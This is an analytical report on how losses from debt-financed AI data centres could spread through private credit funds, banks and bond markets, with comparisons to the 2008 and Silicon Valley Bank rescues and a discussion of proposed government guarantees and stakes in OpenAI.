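The riskier slices of data centre debt belong mainly to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, BDCs and other private debt funds. Many of these have borrowed much less or can limit withdrawals. But Vamvakidis and Wu of the IMF point to another way private lenders could run short of cash. Direct-lending funds have promised to lend companies more money on request, and in a crisis many companies would ask at the same time.

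For example, a fund has $100 of loans, $50 of it funded by investors, and has promised its borrowers another $12 on demand. It has $4 in cash and a $10 credit line from its bank. If borrowers ask for the full $12 and investors withdraw 5% of their $50, the fund needs $14.50 but has only $14. It can close that gap by limiting withdrawals. But if the bank also halves the credit line, the fund has only $9 to meet the $12 it promised. It must then sell loans quickly or leave some borrowers without money they were counting on, and those borrowers may have nothing to do with AI.

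Vamvakidis and Wu add that pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers and own more assets that are hard to sell. They could all need cash at the same time and sell the same assets to get it.

The main reply comes from Hepp, who argues that many AI lenders don't depend on short-term loans and can renegotiate privately with a struggling borrower. This makes a sudden run less likely, but it also gives outsiders less warning of how large the losses have become.

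### Do banks lend to the holders?

The Federal Reserve found that the biggest American bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the firms that build and finance data centres. These firms include large technology companies, data centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and electricity companies. The total therefore covers much more than bank lending to private credit, and a good part of it depends on companies as financially strong as Microsoft.

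Banks usually get paid before the other investors. Suppose the owners of a data centre worth $100 owe $80 to a private credit fund, and the fund borrowed $40 of that from a bank. If the data centre loses value, the owners lose the first $20 and the fund loses the next $40, so the bank loses money only if the value falls by more than 60%. A bank whose claim covers many different loans is safer still. Chips can lose 60% of their value in three years, but the borrower would normally have repaid much of its loan by then.

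The largest American banks have roughly $1 trillion of core capital between them. If they lost 13% of their entire exposure, the top of Hepp's range, they would lose about $130 billion, or 13% of that capital. They would survive, but they would probably cut lending to rebuild their capital, which would hurt ordinary companies.

Some banks elsewhere are weaker. In the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu say that these banks' links with funds and other non-bank lenders are deepening. A bank that falls below the requirement has not failed, but it has to raise more capital or shrink, and selling new shares would be hard in a bad year for AI.

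Banks could also lose money through their hedge fund clients. The Bank of England warns that forced selling by heavily indebted investors could disrupt markets and pass losses back to the banks that lend to them. Barr thinks strong capital at the largest banks would help stop such losses from spreading.

### Do governments have less room to respond?

High government debt adds to the problem inflation already poses for central banks. The IMF thinks policymakers are much less able than in the past to support an economy after a shock, and the ECB reports that investors expect interest rates to rise further.

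This premise matters less for the lenders' losses than for a recession. If a government borrowed $140 billion at 5% to cover Hepp's upper estimate, it would pay $7 billion a year in interest, while the United States already pays about $1 trillion. A recession would cost far more, because tax revenue would fall and spending on unemployment benefits would rise.

A central bank can also lend to a sound firm that has run out of cash, at no cost to taxpayers if the loan is repaid. The obstacle may be political. Judge expects the Fed to face enormous pressure to support private lenders and data centre debt, as it supported money market funds in 2020. He thinks a bailout of both AI and Wall Street would probably destroy what remains of the Fed's independence, because the public likes AI even less than it liked Wall Street in 2007.

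Trouble in government bonds could also make an AI crash worse. Vamvakidis and Wu explain that higher bond yields hurt AI shares and reduce the value of the bonds that investors use as collateral. A hedge fund that holds both might have to repay loans backed by its bonds while its shares were falling. The Bank of England is most concerned about a combination like this, in which several weaknesses cause trouble at once.

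### Furman's comparison with 2007

Furman accepts that any big problem hidden by the AI boom would appear in the financial system, but thinks the risk that AI losses would spread as mortgage losses did is relatively low, though not zero.

| | Around the 2008 crisis | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage of firms holding the risky assets | 30–40 times or more | About 2 times at BDCs |
| How those firms funded themselves | Often with overnight loans | Mostly with longer-term money |
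| Household debt | 98% of GDP at its peak | 66% of GDP |
| Share of income that households spend on debt payments | 16% | 11% |

Furman's argument rests mainly on leverage. Low household debt also helps because people who lose their jobs in a bust would be less likely to default on their loans and cause losses at banks. But business debt and share valuations are higher than in 2007, and late payments by households have risen from unusually low levels to about normal.

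However, Furman's leverage figure covers BDCs and leaves out the heavy borrowing by the projects they lend to. Hedge funds are also far more indebted than BDCs, and they are the investors most likely to sell assets unrelated to AI.

Furman also finds it reassuring that everyone is nervous, because crises tend to begin with assets that people wrongly consider safe.

By that test, the AI debt to worry about is the debt people still consider safe. One example is the senior notes for Anthropic's chips. Another is Hyperion's bonds, which at first paid only 2¼ percentage points more than US government bonds. A loss on such debt would surprise its owners much more than a loss on CoreWeave's bonds. It would be most dangerous if the owners had used the debt as collateral for overnight loans, as firms did with mortgage securities before 2008.

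Nervousness discourages lenders from taking too much risk during a boom, but nervous lenders also pull out faster when bad news comes. Barr warns that complex financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because investors can't tell who has the losses.

### How strong are the official warnings?

| Institution | Main concern | Main reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, June 2026 | A correction could be faster than past banking crises | In January, its economists had judged the risks moderate |
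| IMF, October 2026 | An AI correction is one of three main risks to markets | Banks worldwide are resilient overall |
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Fast-growing debt and complex financing could create weaknesses | The banking system is sound and resilient |
| ECB, November 2026 | AI losses could reach banks through other financial firms | Banks have little direct exposure and plenty of capital |
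| Bank of England, November 2026 | Trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread | Little has spread so far, and British banks have been resilient |

These are warnings that a crisis could happen, not forecasts that one will. The Bank of England gives the strongest warning about contagion, saying that AI financing is making it "increasingly likely for stress in one area to propagate to another". But it doesn't say how likely. The phrase could describe a rise from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%.

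Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, told the South China Morning Post that the links between financial firms could make a correction "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" (Wu, 2026, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*). *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) goes much further, drawing a comparison with the damage to credit markets in 2008. Zhang's remark alone doesn't support that comparison, because a fast fall can still be small. His remark also seems to conflict with Hepp's expectation of slow losses, though Zhang could be right about shares and traded bonds and Hepp about private loans.

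The IMF asks for the most action. Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to limit borrowing in AI, private credit and other parts of the non-bank system. They suggest requiring banks to hold extra capital against loans to these sectors and capping how much each bank can lend to them. These steps make sense even if regulators think a crisis is unlikely, because the rules take years to write and cost little compared with a crisis.

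The Federal Reserve has only recently looked closely at the subject. In August, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that the Fed didn't know enough about who was financing the boom, but called a prediction of another financial crisis "unwarranted". The Fed's November report had a section on data centre borrowing, unlike the previous five. Three days later, Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said its staff had started to model several futures for AI, including a disappointing one.

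The Fed is fairly calm overall. It sees a moderate risk that financial firms will suddenly lose their funding, and notes that fewer banks now depend on the kinds of deposits that customers are most likely to withdraw in a panic. But its information stops at 28 October, a week before the sharpest fall in AI shares. The Fed also found that banks still have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate loans and bonds, which would grow if interest rates rose further.

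The Fed's report also includes a New York Fed survey in which 87% of respondents named AI as a leading risk to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months, up from 50% in the spring. The survey is tiny, with 20 of 23 people naming AI in the autumn, compared with 10 of 20 in the spring. Respondents could name several risks, and some meant cyberattacks that use AI. According to 樊, they thought that cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt, rather than AI, would have the most serious consequences.

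### What contagion would look like

If losses were spreading, the signs would appear among borrowers and markets with little connection to AI. More bad news about AI companies would not be enough to show this, because CoreWeave could default and its lenders could lose money without anyone else having trouble borrowing.

| Where to look | Trouble limited to AI | Contagion | Position in autumn 2026 |
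|---|---|---|---|
| Company bonds | AI companies pay more to borrow | Sound companies in other industries also pay much more, or can't borrow | The extra interest on company bonds was below its long-run median |
| Government bonds | They trade normally | Hedge funds have to sell, and dealers offer much lower prices to sellers than they charge buyers | British government bonds traded normally |
| Private credit | Funds lower the value of their AI loans | Banks cut the funds' credit lines, and the funds stop lending to other companies | BDCs were limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than arriving |
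| Banks | They lose money on some AI loans | Other banks charge them more, or they reduce lending to everyone | The Fed judged banks sound |

Trouble would probably appear first in the markets for government bonds and short-term loans between financial firms, because investors trade in them all day. A jump in the cost of borrowing against government bonds soon after a fall in AI shares would be a worrying sign, especially if hedge funds were selling bonds at the same time. A rise in bond yields alone would be a much weaker sign, since higher energy prices can also cause it.

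Reported values in private credit change too slowly to be a good guide to losses. Better signs of trouble would be many companies suddenly drawing all the credit that funds had promised them, or borrowers starting to add interest to their debt instead of paying it in cash. The losses would have spread beyond AI if supermarkets or hospitals then found it harder to renew loans because their lenders had lost money on data centres.

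## The rescues of 2008 and of Silicon Valley Bank

If an AI crash made it hard for supermarkets or hospitals to borrow, the government would come under pressure to step in. In 2008 and 2009, American officials rescued the insurer AIG and two carmakers but let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. In 2023, they protected the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank.

| | Stated reason | Legal power | Who was protected | Who lost | Result for the public |
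|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Its failure would have devastated the financial system | Federal Reserve emergency loan, then the TARP rescue fund | Trading partners, lenders and policyholders | Shareholders, whose stake shrank to as little as 8% | Gain of about $2.3 billion |
| Lehman | Officials said it lacked the security for a loan | None used to save it | Most brokerage customers | Shareholders and bondholders | No rescue cost, but a much worse crisis |
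| GM and Chrysler | About 1.1 million jobs | TARP | Many workers, suppliers and dealers | Shareholders and many lenders | Cost of $12.1 billion |
| The two banks | Runs could have spread to other banks | Systemic risk exception | All depositors | Shareholders and some bondholders | $16.7 billion, charged to large banks |

The AIG and carmaker results come from *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023), a summary by the GAO, Congress's auditor. The bank figure comes from *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits.

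### AIG and Lehman

AIG had sold credit default swaps on mortgage securities, and in September 2008 it could not raise the cash its trading partners were demanding as collateral. On 16 September, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. It used section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which then allowed an emergency loan to any company that could not borrow elsewhere and could offer good enough collateral. The Treasury later invested $67.8 billion in AIG from TARP, the $700 billion rescue fund that Congress created that October.

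The TARP investment in AIG lost $15.2 billion. But the government had also received AIG shares outside TARP, and it sold them for $17.5 billion, which turned the loss into a gain. AIG's trading partners, many of them large banks, were paid in full.

Officials later said they could not legally save Lehman because it did not have enough good assets to secure a loan. The economist Laurence Ball argues that it did have enough and that officials chose not to lend. Lehman's bondholders eventually recovered less than half of what they were owed. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt also lost money, which led investors to pull out of similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed funds across the industry.

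TARP's final cost was $31.1 billion, and its housing programmes cost $31.4 billion. The rest of TARP, including the carmakers and AIG, therefore made about $0.3 billion before administrative costs. The help still had a cost, because the government took large risks for a low return. TARP's main bank programme charged banks 5% a year for the first five years. A few weeks earlier, the investor Warren Buffett had charged Goldman Sachs 10% for similar shares. On the $10 billion that Goldman received from TARP, the difference was worth $500 million a year.

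### The carmakers

GM and Chrysler ran short of cash in late 2008, after car sales collapsed and banks stopped lending. Congress did not pass a bill to help them. The TARP law allowed the Treasury to buy assets from "financial firms" and did not mention manufacturers, but the Bush administration used the fund anyway. The White House's *Financing Assistance to Facilitate the Restructuring of Auto Manufacturers* (2008) justified this with the words "since Congress failed to act". It estimated that the automakers' collapse would cost about 1.1 million jobs, including those at suppliers and dealers, and reduce economic growth by more than one percentage point.

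The loans came with strict conditions. The companies had to limit executives' pay, give up their corporate jets, stop paying dividends and open their books. The government could block any transaction above $100 million, and its loans ranked ahead of other debts where the law allowed. The White House also set targets that the companies could miss if they explained why:

- Swap two-thirds of their unsecured debt for shares.
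- Pay half of what they owed to a retiree health fund in shares.
- Match the wages and work rules of foreign carmakers' American factories by the end of 2009.

The White House said it would demand its money back from any company that was not viable by 31 March 2009. When the date came, President Obama rejected GM's plan but gave it two more months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014). Some of GM's creditors refused the terms offered, and GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June. The government lent it another $30 billion during the bankruptcy, and a smaller company emerged after 40 days. GM's first loan had been $13.4 billion, and its total support reached $50.2 billion. Once the government had lent that much, letting GM collapse would have meant losing the earlier loans as well.

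GM's old shareholders lost everything. The Treasury received 60.8% of the new company, and the rest went to the retiree health fund, the governments of Canada and Ontario, and the old bondholders, who got 10%. The Treasury needed an average of more than $45 a share to break even, but sold its shares for between $27.50 and $38.32.

| $ billion | Paid out | Cash back | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
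| GM | 50.2 | 39.7 | 10.5 |
| Chrysler | 10.9 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| Other support, mainly for the car lender GMAC | 18.6 | 21.3 | Gain of 2.7 |
| Whole programme | 79.7 | 70.6 | 9.1 |

The Chrysler figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *TARP Assistance for Chrysler*, and the programme's totals from the U.S. Treasury's *TARP Tracker from October 2008 to December 2020* (2020). The GAO puts the cost at $12.1 billion, which is more than the cash shortfall, probably because it includes interest on the money the government borrowed. Both amounts are far below the $40 billion loss that the Congressional Budget Office expected in 2009, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011), which monitored TARP.

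These figures leave out a tax benefit. A company that changes hands in bankruptcy normally loses the right to deduct its past losses from future profits. The tax authorities did not count the government's stake as a change of control, so the new GM kept $45 billion of past losses and other costs to deduct. At the 35% tax rate at the time, these deductions could have saved GM up to $15.8 billion, more than the $10.5 billion shortfall. Part of this came back to the government, because lower future taxes should have made its GM shares more valuable.

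*The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies*, a book chapter, argues that the government distorted the bankruptcy process and that an ordinary bankruptcy, perhaps with some public help, might have saved both companies. But a bankrupt manufacturer needs loans to keep its factories open. Ford had borrowed $23.5 billion before the crisis by mortgaging all its assets, but by the end of 2008 few private lenders could have offered GM anything similar. The government could still have provided the loan and left the courts to decide who got what.

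An AI company that failed while credit markets were working would have a weaker case for public money, because private lenders could pay to keep its data centres running during bankruptcy. WorldCom kept operating this way in 2002. The company would also find it hard to repeat the carmakers' main argument, that a rescue would save jobs, since data centres employ few people once they are built.

### Silicon Valley Bank

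Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It had bought long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit. On 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day, and Signature Bank in New York two days later.

The FDIC normally has to handle a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund, so large depositors often lose money. The systemic risk exception allows it to protect them if the usual method would endanger the wider financial system. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must both recommend this, and the Treasury secretary must agree after consulting the president. They all agreed on 12 March, two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed.

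The law makes the banking industry pay for the exception. The FDIC charged about 110 banking groups, those with more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits, out of nearly 4,400 insured banks. For example, a bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits paid a fee on $20 billion of them. The fee was 0.0336% for each of seven quarters and 0.0297% for the eighth, or 0.265% in total:

$20 billion × 0.265% = $53 million

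Taxpayers did not pay this bill directly, but the banks may have passed some of it on to customers through higher fees or lower interest on savings.

The Federal Reserve also used section 13(3) to offer banks loans secured by government bonds, which it valued at face value. A bank with a bond that would repay $100 but was worth only $85 in the market could therefore borrow $100. The programme was open to sound banks across the country, but its terms were generous to those that had made the same mistake as Silicon Valley Bank.

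In each rescue, officials expected one failure to cause others within days or weeks, and they could find a law that let them act. Size alone does not explain which companies the government helped. Lehman, which was not rescued, had about three times the assets of Silicon Valley Bank.

### What the law allows now

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress took away the Federal Reserve's power to lend to a single failing company, as it had to AIG. The rule that the Federal Reserve (2015) adopted to carry out the change allows emergency lending only if:

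- The programme provides cash to a market or part of the financial system, and at least five borrowers are eligible.
- Its purpose is not to save particular companies from bankruptcy, however many there are.
- The borrowers are solvent and pay a penalty interest rate.
- The security is good enough to protect taxpayers from losses.
- At least five members of the Fed's board vote for the programme, except in some emergencies, and the Treasury secretary approves it.

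The solvency condition could be the hardest to apply to AI lenders. In the CoreWeave example, the chips securing a loan could be worth more than the remaining debt or nothing at all, depending on how long they last. A fund with many such loans might be insolvent or just short of cash, and the Fed can help only if it is solvent. Officials would have to decide which within days, perhaps while nobody was buying used chips.

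The Fed can still help large companies outside finance. In 2020, it set up a programme to buy company bonds, which Seligson (2025) traces to section 13(3) and the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law. The programme bought only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds, including the debt of companies as strong as Apple. The announcement supported the bond market more than the purchases did, because investors who knew that the Fed would buy became willing to buy too. The programme relied on money that Congress had given the Treasury to absorb losses. Congress later barred the Treasury from using its standing emergency fund to back the same kind of programme, so repeating it on those terms would probably need a new vote.

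Dodd-Frank created a separate process, orderly liquidation, for large financial firms that are not banks. The FDIC takes over the firm and winds it down. It can borrow from the Treasury to keep essential operations going, but shareholders and creditors bear the losses, and other large financial firms cover any remaining cost.

None of these laws was written for AI companies. The table shows how they would probably apply.

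| | Federal Reserve emergency lending | Other existing powers | Probably needs Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Could support the whole market for company bonds, including the hyperscaler's | FDIC could protect its deposits if its bank failed | A large loan to, or investment in, that company alone |
| AI lab | Little direct help, unless the programme covered companies without credit ratings | FDIC could protect its deposits | The same |
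| Life insurer | Could lend to many investors against the kinds of securities it owns | State supervisors and guarantee schemes; orderly liquidation for some parent companies | New capital, as AIG received |
| Private credit fund | Could lend to solvent funds in a broad programme | Orderly liquidation, if its failure threatened the financial system | Money to cover its losses |

The law therefore makes it easier to help an AI company's lenders than the company itself. A broad programme could lend against securities backed by data centre rents, as the Fed did with securities backed by car and student loans after 2008. That might let financially sound data centre owners renew their loans, but it could not replace rent that an AI lab had stopped paying.

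The need for a vote in Congress does not reliably prevent a rescue in a crisis. The House of Representatives rejected the first version of TARP on 29 September 2008, shares plunged, and Congress passed a revised version four days later. A president may also use money that Congress approved for another purpose, as Bush did for the carmakers.

### Do political connections help?

Governments have more reason to rescue large companies than small ones because the failure of a large company hurts more people. Large companies also tend to have more political influence, so comparing them with small ones can't show whether influence affects which companies get rescued.

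In *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (2006), Faccio, Masulis and McConnell tried to separate the two. They identified 450 listed companies in 35 countries that had political connections at the start of 1997. Usually a top executive or large shareholder was a minister, a member of parliament or the head of state, or a relative or friend of one. They matched each company with an unconnected one of similar size in the same industry, and in the same country where possible. Over the next six years, governments bailed out 51 of the connected companies (11.3%) and 20 of the unconnected ones (4.4%).

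The connected companies were still somewhat larger than their matches, so Faccio and colleagues also adjusted for size, debt, profits and other differences. After these adjustments, connected companies were about twice as likely to be bailed out as unconnected ones. In countries that received no loans from the IMF or World Bank, the estimated chance of a bailout was 4.9% for a connected company and 2.2% for an unconnected one. In countries that did receive such loans, the chances were 18.8% and 9.2%. Larger companies were also more likely to be bailed out, whether or not they had connections.

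The result may not carry over to American technology companies. Malaysia and Thailand, which had a severe financial crisis in those years, account for 28 of the 51 bailouts of connected companies. Without those two countries, the rates fall to 6.8% and 3.9%, before adjusting for other differences. Only ten of the connected companies were American, and just one received a bailout. The definition also leaves out lobbying and campaign donations, the usual ways American companies seek influence.

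*The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) studied those channels in TARP's main bank programme. It left out the eight large firms that received money when the programme began, since the government would probably have supported them anyway. Of the other 529 banks, 424 applied and regulators approved 337. The table shows how much each kind of connection raised the chance of approval, after adjusting for size and financial health.

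| Connection | Increase in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury or a bank regulator | 9.1 percentage points |
| Headquarters in the district of a member of a key House finance committee | 6.3 points |
| Much higher spending on lobbying for the bank's size (one standard deviation) | 7.6 points |
| Much higher campaign donations for the bank's size (one standard deviation) | 5.0 points |

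Duchin and Sosyura tested whether connected banks were simply better run, and so better both at hiring former officials and at filling in applications. They looked at connections that should not have helped, such as a director with a government background who had already left the board, or donations to candidates who lost, and found that these made little difference. The connected banks also did worse than the others after they received the money, which suggests that officials were not using their contacts to find the strongest applicants.

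*Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* also finds that politically active banks received more money and received it sooner. But the programme limited each bank's money to between 1% and 3% of its assets, adjusted for risk, so a bank ten times as large could get ten times as much without any political influence.

Connections changed some decisions in these studies, but most banks without them were still approved. Regulators approved about 77% of applicants without a connected director and 86% of those with one. The typical bank in the study received about $32 million, so officials could favour one without attracting much attention. A rescue of Oracle or OpenAI would be a single, very public decision. Connections can fail in such a case, as they did when the government let Lehman collapse even though a cousin of President Bush was one of its senior executives.

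Influence could matter more in the design of a broad programme. Officials would have to choose which securities qualified, how to value chips and whether companies without credit ratings could take part. A small change to any of these rules could be worth billions of dollars to one company, even if the rule appeared to apply to everyone.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear part of the loss. A government can create it without promising anything. Suppose a lender must charge an AI company $6 a year on every $100 of debt to cover its expected losses from default. If the lender believes the government would repay lenders in half of all defaults, it needs to charge only $3. The company can then borrow more cheaply and build more.

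The companies in Faccio and colleagues' study fit this pattern. Those with political connections had debt averaging 28% of their assets, compared with 25% for the others. Lenders may have been counting on bailouts, although politicians could also have pressed them to lend.

*Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, also by Duchin and Sosyura, provides more direct evidence by comparing American banks that regulators approved for TARP money with banks they turned down. In an early version of the paper, the banks that received money took significantly more risk afterwards but made few additional loans. Their capital ratios, which regulators watch most closely, made them look safer.

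How much moral hazard a rescue creates depends on whom it protects. GM's owners lost everything, so its rescue gave shareholders elsewhere little reason to be careless. AIG's trading partners and Silicon Valley Bank's depositors got all their money back, which gave others in their position less reason to check whether a firm is safe before trusting it with their money. Even in the car industry, the Congressional Oversight Panel thought in 2011 that moral hazard "lingers", because large companies and their lenders had seen that the government might step in.

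In late 2026, lenders did not seem to be counting on a rescue of the weakest AI companies. Few investors would have demanded 15% a year from CoreWeave if they had expected the government to repay them. It is harder to tell for Microsoft or Alphabet, because their profits are enough to explain their low borrowing costs.

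## OpenAI and the question of a federal guarantee

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the US government could guarantee loans for AI chips. OpenAI took back the suggestion within hours, and a White House adviser ruled out a bailout the next day. The public can also take on a company's risks in other ways, and OpenAI had already asked for some of them in writing.

### Friar's remark

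On 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that she hoped "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" sources would help pay for the newest chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Asked for details, she began with "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which she said would lower the cost of borrowing and let companies borrow a larger share of the price. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and Friar answered "Exactly". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, later quoted the exchange in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Warren 2026).

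That evening, Friar wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop" and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She said she had meant that companies and the government both had a part in building industrial capacity. Her explanation does not fit the interview well, because she had described what a guarantee would do for borrowers and then confirmed that she meant a federal one. Her denial is more believable if it meant only that OpenAI had not applied for a guarantee.

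On 6 November, Altman went further, writing that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres and that "taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. He also suggested that governments could build and own computing centres for their own use, CIOL reports.

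David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote the same day that there would be no federal bailout. He said the country had at least five leading AI developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place", according to a Reuters story carried by WMBD Radio. A day later, unnamed officials told reporters that a backstop was not being considered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

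### What OpenAI had asked for in writing

Nine days before the interview, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had sent a public letter to the White House science office. Lehane (2025) asked it to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to AI data centres, AI servers and electrical parts such as transformers. This tax credit already gives companies back 35% of what they invest in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

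The request for the credit was potentially much larger than Friar's. If the credit covered all of the $750 billion that S&P expects the five largest cloud companies to spend in 2026, it would cost the public about $260 billion, nearly twice the $140 billion at the top of Hepp's range for lenders' losses in a severe market fall. The real cost would be lower, because some of the spending is abroad and some would not qualify, but the public would pay it even if the boom continued.

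Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially those facing Chinese competition in materials such as copper and electrical steel. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren described this as a request for guarantees or grants that could prop up OpenAI's data centres. Her description goes further than his request, because he wanted the tax credit for data centres and the guarantees for their suppliers. Cheaper transformers would also help everyone who uses the electricity grid.

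An earlier request is harder to reconcile with Altman's denial. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged the Energy Department to provide "capital and credit enhancement to drive massive infrastructure investment". Credit enhancement is anything that makes a loan safer for the lender, and a government guarantee is among the strongest forms. Altman could still truthfully say that OpenAI had not sought a guarantee specifically for its own data centres, but few companies would have gained more from an industry-wide programme.

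Warren wrote to Sacks and the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, on 18 November to ask whether anyone at the White House had discussed a backstop with AI companies and whether officials had a plan for one. Sacks had not replied by 28 January, when she sent Altman a longer list of questions. She asked which forms of support OpenAI had requested, what it would do if its models stopped improving, and whether it would share any gains from public support with taxpayers.

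Warren also estimated that OpenAI's revenue could fall $300 billion short of the $1.4 trillion it then planned to spend over eight years. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, a total of $1.1 trillion. She left out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027, which would shrink the gap. But she also counted all revenue as available for computing, although OpenAI has to pay its staff, so the true gap could easily be larger.

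### Who pays, and when

These proposals differ in when the public pays and whose losses it covers. In this invented example, the owners of a $100 million data centre put in $20 million and borrow $80 million. In the bad case, demand collapses before they repay any of the loan, and the site sells for $50 million.

| Support | When the public pays | Public's cost if demand holds ($ million) | Public's cost if demand collapses ($ million) | Who loses less in a collapse |
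|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit of 35% | When the owners build | 35 | 35 | Owners and lenders |
| Guarantee of the whole loan | After a default | 0 | 30 | Lenders |
| Contract to buy $10 million of computing a year for five years | As the government receives the computing | 0 | 25, if the market price halves | Owners and lenders |
| Purchase of half the owners' shares | At the start | 0, and a share of any profit | 10 | The other owners, who put in less |
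| Bailout of the lenders | After a default | 0 | 30 | Lenders |

The tax credit protects lenders by reducing how much the owners have to borrow. With $35 million from the public and $20 million of their own money, the owners would need a loan of only $45 million. A sale at $50 million would repay the loan in full and leave the owners $5 million, while the public would bear most of the loss.

A guarantee and a bailout cost the government the same if the borrower can't repay, but they affect lenders differently beforehand. A lender with a guarantee knows it will get its money back, so it charges less interest and checks the borrower less carefully. If a guarantee had cut the interest on CoreWeave's 2025 chip-backed loans from 9% to 5%, it would have saved the company $400 million a year for every $10 billion borrowed. The government could charge a fee for a guarantee, but it can demand more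 in a bailout, as it did from GM's owners and managers, because the company can't raise money elsewhere.

A purchase contract is the easiest of these to defend, since the government gets computing in return. It becomes a subsidy if the government pays more than the market price or buys computing it does not need. If the company goes bankrupt, it may be unable to deliver, but the government would normally stop paying then.

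### From guarantees to shares

By mid-2026, officials and AI companies were discussing a different arrangement, in which the public would own part of the companies. Altman had first suggested this to President Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). Companies would give shares to the government voluntarily, and the returns could go to American households as dividends. On 5 June, Trump said such a partnership "would be a beautiful thing", as *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports.

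Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the big AI companies and the power to block harmful decisions. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, opposed public ownership and warned of "corporate-government fusion". He worried more about a government using AI to control what people read and think than about it losing money on the shares.

The companies also disagreed, with OpenAI willing to donate shares and Anthropic staying out, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* reports that Trump's remarks surprised some companies. In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI labs but said he "might" take shares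 in them. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $320 for each American household. Existing shareholders would bear the cost of giving the public this stake. The public would put in no cash, so it could lose only the stake itself.

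A donated stake could still make a later rescue more likely. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the government's potential conflict of interest as both regulator and part-owner of OpenAI. A president who had promised households a share of AI profits would also find it embarrassing to let the company fail. That pressure would be political rather than financial, and $320 per household is probably too little to decide the matter. A 50% stake would be worth ten times as much and would be harder to abandon.

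### What would survive a bankruptcy

In her November letter, Warren makes the best-known version of the claim that the government would rescue OpenAI whatever officials say. She suspects that OpenAI may be deliberately tying itself to the government and the economy until officials have no choice but to save it. Its contracts don't prove that intention, because a company that expected huge demand would sign them too. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the claim requires that its failure would hurt many others or that the country needs it for national security. On this view, its political connections would then help it make its case to officials, and those who had promised to refuse would give in.

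The technology journalist Reed Albergotti doubts that OpenAI's failure would do that much harm. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (2025), he argues that technology companies are unlike banks and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. When a bank closes, its customers may lose the money they need for wages and rent, whereas most ChatGPT users could switch to a competitor the same day.

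OpenAI's customers might not have to switch providers if it went bankrupt. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a company keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts, and under Chapter 7 a trustee sells its assets to repay creditors. Data centres and chips would still work under a new owner. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so a buyer with the necessary chips and engineers could keep running it. The buyer would have to act quickly, because the best researchers could leave and newer models would soon make the old one less valuable.

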